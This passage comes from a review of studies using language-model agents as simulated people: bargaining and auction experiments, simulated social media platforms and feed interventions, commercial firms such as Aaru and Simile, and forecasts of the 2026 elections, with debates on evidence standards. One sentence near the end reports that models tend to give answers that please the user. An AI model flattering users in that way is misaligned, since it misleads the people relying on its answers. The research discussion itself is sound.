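5. The program asks about the outcome and estimates the effect of each cause with a linear regression.

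The program sets the causes, so any difference in the outcome must come from them or from chance. In an open-ended simulation like Smallville, researchers have to work out from pages of text afterwards what caused what.

In one study, the only input was "two people bargaining over a mug". GPT-4 chose whether they reached a deal as the outcome. It proposed three causes: the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's emotional attachment to the mug. Nine budgets from $3 to $25, nine minimum prices in the same range and five levels of attachment made 405 conversations. The fitted equation was

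chance of a deal = constant + 0.037 × budget − 0.035 × minimum price − 0.025 × attachment

where attachment rises by 1 with each level. All three effects were statistically significant, though attachment only just (P = 0.044).

Most of this result follows from arithmetic. If the buyer and seller always made a deal when the budget covered the minimum price, and never otherwise, they would make a deal for 45 of the 81 pairs of prices that the program chose. The same regression would then give nearly the same numbers.

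| | GPT-4 agents | One-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end in a deal | 50% | 56% |
| Effect of one more dollar in the budget | +3.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Effect of one more dollar on the minimum price | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Effect of one more level of attachment | −2.5 points | None |

Only the effect of attachment is new. A seller with extreme attachment was about 10 percentage points less likely to sell than one with none. An economist would ask why attachment matters once the minimum price is fixed, since sellers who love a mug should already have raised that price. Attached sellers may bargain harder, or GPT-4 may have been following a prompt that described someone reluctant to sell. An experiment with real mugs could show whether attachment has the same effect on people.

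The other scenarios gave equally unsurprising results, as Manning and colleagues admit. In a simulated bail hearing, each earlier conviction raised bail by about $522, while the number of cases the judge had already heard that day had no clear effect. A lawyer who had passed the bar exam was 75 percentage points more likely to get a job, and height made no difference.

Running a simulation can still produce information that the model does not give when asked directly. In 343 simulated auctions, three bidders with budgets of $50 to $350 competed for a piece of art. Auction theory predicts a price close to the second-highest budget, and it was typically off by about $11 in the auctions that finished within 20 statements. When Manning and colleagues described the auctions to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the prices, it was typically off by about $93. GPT-4 correctly guessed the direction of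 10 of the 12 effects across the four scenarios, but its estimates of their size were on average 13 times too large.

The linear equation fitted to the auctions can also get the price wrong. If the budgets are $100, $200 and $300, raising the highest to $350 should leave the price near $200, but the equation adds about $15. The price depends on the second-highest budget, which was not among the causes the researchers had chosen. Manning and colleagues think their program could have found it by testing more candidates. Running all four scenarios took about five hours and just over $1,000, so testing more would be cheap, but somebody would still have to run the experiment with people to learn whether the results apply beyond GPT-4's agents.

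### Trying out a change to a platform

A simulation can test an intervention only if its agents respond to the change as people would, which takes more than matching how people behave now. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tests six proposed changes to social media on a simulated platform with 500 agents, whose personas are based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen agents write posts about news headlines, repost other posts or follow other users. GPT-4o-mini generates the agents' decisions. Each timeline shows ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from other accounts.

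Even without any intervention, most agents followed their own side. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

Here E is the number of ties between the political camps and I is the number within them. The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of ties crossed camps. Followers were also distributed very unequally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one user has them all, was 0.83. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

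| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Reposts spread more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | More ties between camps and less advantage for partisan users, but slightly more unequal attention |
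| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Favouring empathetic posts raised the E–I index to −0.74, so about 13% of ties crossed between camps. No change solved all three problems, and Larooij and Törnberg suggest the causes may lie in the basic design of social media, where people's reactions to posts also determine who becomes visible.

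They say that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms. But half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Replacing those posts with recent ones cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. So the algorithm seems to have caused much of the inequality in followers, and their claim fits the political segregation better.

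Larooij and Törnberg made each change to their simulated platform more extreme than a real platform would, and treated the effects as upper limits. The effects are upper limits only if the agents respond at least as strongly as people do. Simulated partisans tend to hold the full set of their side's opinions, so they may be less open to the other side's posts than real partisans are. Showing partisans more opposing posts could therefore fail in the simulation but work on a real platform.

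Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic simulation with two other models and saw the same patterns, but the results for the six interventions come only from GPT-4o-mini, with five runs each. To trust the ranking of the interventions, we would need to know that it holds with other models and that agents choose what to repost and whom to follow much as real users do when they see the same posts. Larooij and Törnberg call their results a starting point for further study, which seems right.

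### Checking a simulated intervention against people

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated intervention with one that researchers had tried on people. The aim was to get users to engage more with reliable news. The simulation built on OASIS, the simulator that replayed real Twitter posts, and the analysis covered 13,835 agents, each described only by a name, age, gender and education. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

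| Feed | News engagements per agent per step |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 |
| Two added, shown as posted by celebrities | 0.347 |
| Four added | 0.363 |
| Two added, placed near the top | 1.618 |

Placing news near the top worked by far the best, but this result may not carry over to people. In the unchanged feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People scroll through a feed, while GPT-4o-mini receives all 40 posts in one prompt, and language models are known to treat the parts of a long prompt unequally. The researchers warn against trusting the size of this effect.

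The researchers compared their results for the added posts with a 2024 field experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations to show people more news. In that experiment, the share of news rose by 12.0 percentage points in people's recommendations and by 16.3 points in what they watched, a ratio of 1.36. In the simulation, the ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

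The ratios can make the match look closer than it is, because agents that picked posts at random would engage with news in proportion to its share of the feed and have a ratio of 1. Above that baseline, people showed an extra interest in news of 0.36, while the agents showed 0.33 in one version and 0.11 in the other. The studies also measured different behavior, with one counting videos watched and the other counting likes, comments, reposts and follows.

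The researchers ran the simulation after the human experiment, so they already knew the result. Li and colleagues say a stronger test would be to publish the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on real users.

### Simulated customers and voters

Elections can test these simulations because forecasters have to commit to a prediction before the result exists. Companies that sell simulated people have also used elections to showcase their products.

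Aaru, a New York company, began by simulating voters. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reports that the company used census and other demographic data to create thousands of AI characters, gave each one the news that someone of that description might follow, and asked how it would vote. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reports that Aaru predicted the result of a Democratic primary in New York that June to within 371 votes.

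Aaru then forecast that Kamala Harris would narrowly win the presidential election, which Donald Trump won. Most of its predictions for that election were wrong, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). Co-founder Cameron Fink replied that 53–47 is not significantly different from 48–52, and compared the forecast to a coin flip. If 53% was Harris's chance of winning, either result would have been only weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

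One very accurate forecast is also weak evidence. If a firm forecasts 20 races and its errors have a standard deviation of five points, there is about an 80% chance that at least one forecast lands within half a point of the result. A buyer therefore needs to see all of the firm's forecasts.

Aaru now works for companies too. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, names McDonald's and the accounting firm EY as clients and values Aaru at nearly $1 billion. It says Aaru repeated a complicated EY survey in one day, with results close to the original. This is a useful check if the survey's results were not in the model's training data. The article also notes that reproducing the past is not the same as predicting the future, and that the industry has no common standard of accuracy.

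Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that in June 2026 Ned Koh, Aaru's other adult co-founder, was telling clients "Do not trust our model". This is good advice, and a client can follow it by asking for a forecast of something it will soon measure anyway, such as next month's sales.

The company Simile builds its simulated people from long interviews, as in the 1,052-person study, while Aaru relies on public and licensed data. Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Companies use its "agentic twins" to test products and brands. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine.

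Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but that is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 1,052-person study, always guessing the most common answer scored about 75% on the adjusted measure. CVS could check its result more directly by trying the recommended approach with some patients and seeing whether more of them take their medicine than other patients do.

### The 2026 midterm elections

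In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tested simulated voters on the 2026 midterms. They gave the voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulated voters favoured Democrats in the House elections by 18.7 points, while the polling average had Democrats ahead by 8.7. Personas with only demographic details had been less favourable to Democrats, so the extra detail moved the estimate in the direction of the polls but overshot them by ten points.

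Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares forecasts from simulated voters with polling averages in 14 competitive Senate races. Verasight created 1,000 personas per state and used GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote. It fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and used polling averages from the same date.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
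|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, so we can remove the part that comes from the lean. This leaves about 6 points for the simulated voters (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)), so much of the gap between the two methods comes from their different leans. Forecasters can't apply one standard correction, because the simulated voters in Jonaitis and colleagues' study leaned the other way.

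The simulation also depended on real surveys, because Verasight had matched its personas to the 2024 results and to Pew's figures on party identification. The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These are the people whose choices are hardest to infer from party loyalty and whom a campaign would most want to know about.

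Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also tested its own method rather than Aaru's or Simile's. Its study design is still stronger than a comparison with past elections, because no model could have had access to the results.

### How much evidence is enough?

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can overcome the method's five main problems. Simulated people are too alike, models misrepresent some groups, and models tend to give answers that please the user. Models can also match human behaviour through a process unlike a human one, and they may fail in situations that existing data do not cover. The researchers suggest richer personas, training on social science data, and asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert instead of playing a person. They regard the difference in process and the unfamiliar situations as the deeper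 problems, which these remedies may not solve.

A chatbot that treats people fairly may be a poor simulator of an unequal society. For example, a company may train its model to avoid stereotypes, so that half of the chief executives it simulates are women. About 90% of chief executives at the largest American companies are men, so this would make a study of those companies less accurate.

Anthis and colleagues want researchers to register a simulation's predictions before collecting human data, and to compare those predictions with people's forecasts. The comparison matters because many results are easy to guess. In Hewitt and colleagues' 70 experiments, GPT-4 scored 0.91 on an adjusted correlation, and members of the public scored 0.84. Simulations would be most useful for results that people guess wrong, and Anthis and colleagues point out that the study did not report GPT-4's accuracy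 on those.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) take a more restrictive view in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. They think simulations should mainly be used to explain social patterns and suggest hypotheses, rather than to replicate or predict them. What researchers may claim depends on whether agents match people on average and whether they vary as much as people do.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses clustered around 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but far fewer fell in between. By Wu and colleagues' standard, a researcher could say that guesses cluster at those numbers, but could not rely on the share of players at each number or treat one agent's reasoning as a person's. If the average guess also differed from people's, a researcher might learn nothing about people from the simulation.

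Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies and found that 14 compared their results with human behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation. Checking variation matters most for questions such as how a riot starts, where a few unusual people can decide the outcome. Of nine studies on questions that depend heavily on variation, four checked both it and the average.

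Sceptics such as Zeng and colleagues object that the method lies between simple models and real data and has the advantages of neither. Larooij and Törnberg see this middle position as a strength because it lets researchers study culture and network structure together. Researchers can settle this by comparing a simulation with simpler models and with methods based on real data on the same question. In the mug experiment, a one-line rule reproduced most of the result, and in the Senate races, ordinary polls were more accurate than the simulation.

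The positions imply different standards for each use. Some entries below extend general arguments to a use that their authors do not discuss separately.

| Use | Anthis and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and hypotheses | Acceptable now, if a study with people follows | The main purpose of simulation, if average behaviour is realistic | A test with people, and a check that a simpler model would not do |
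| Interventions | Registered predictions, with tests of separate parts on people | Realistic averages and variety, for claims about direction more than size | Evidence that agents respond to the change as people do, over repeated runs |
| Forecasts and business decisions | A record of predictions on new data, compared with human forecasts | Not a suitable main goal, and exact figures need a realistic spread of behaviour | Better accuracy than polls or simple statistical models |

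These standards fit the idea behind robustness audits that claims with greater consequences need stricter checks. They differ most on forecasts. A long record of accurate predictions would probably satisfy Anthis and colleagues even if nobody knew how the model made them, while Wu and colleagues would still ask what the simulation had explained.

The celebrity posts in Li and colleagues' simulation would make a good test case. The researchers know of no comparable human study that a model could have learned from, and the simulation predicts that attributing news to celebrities increases engagement by about half. A team could register that prediction, ask some experts and members of the public for their own estimates, and then run the experiment on real users.
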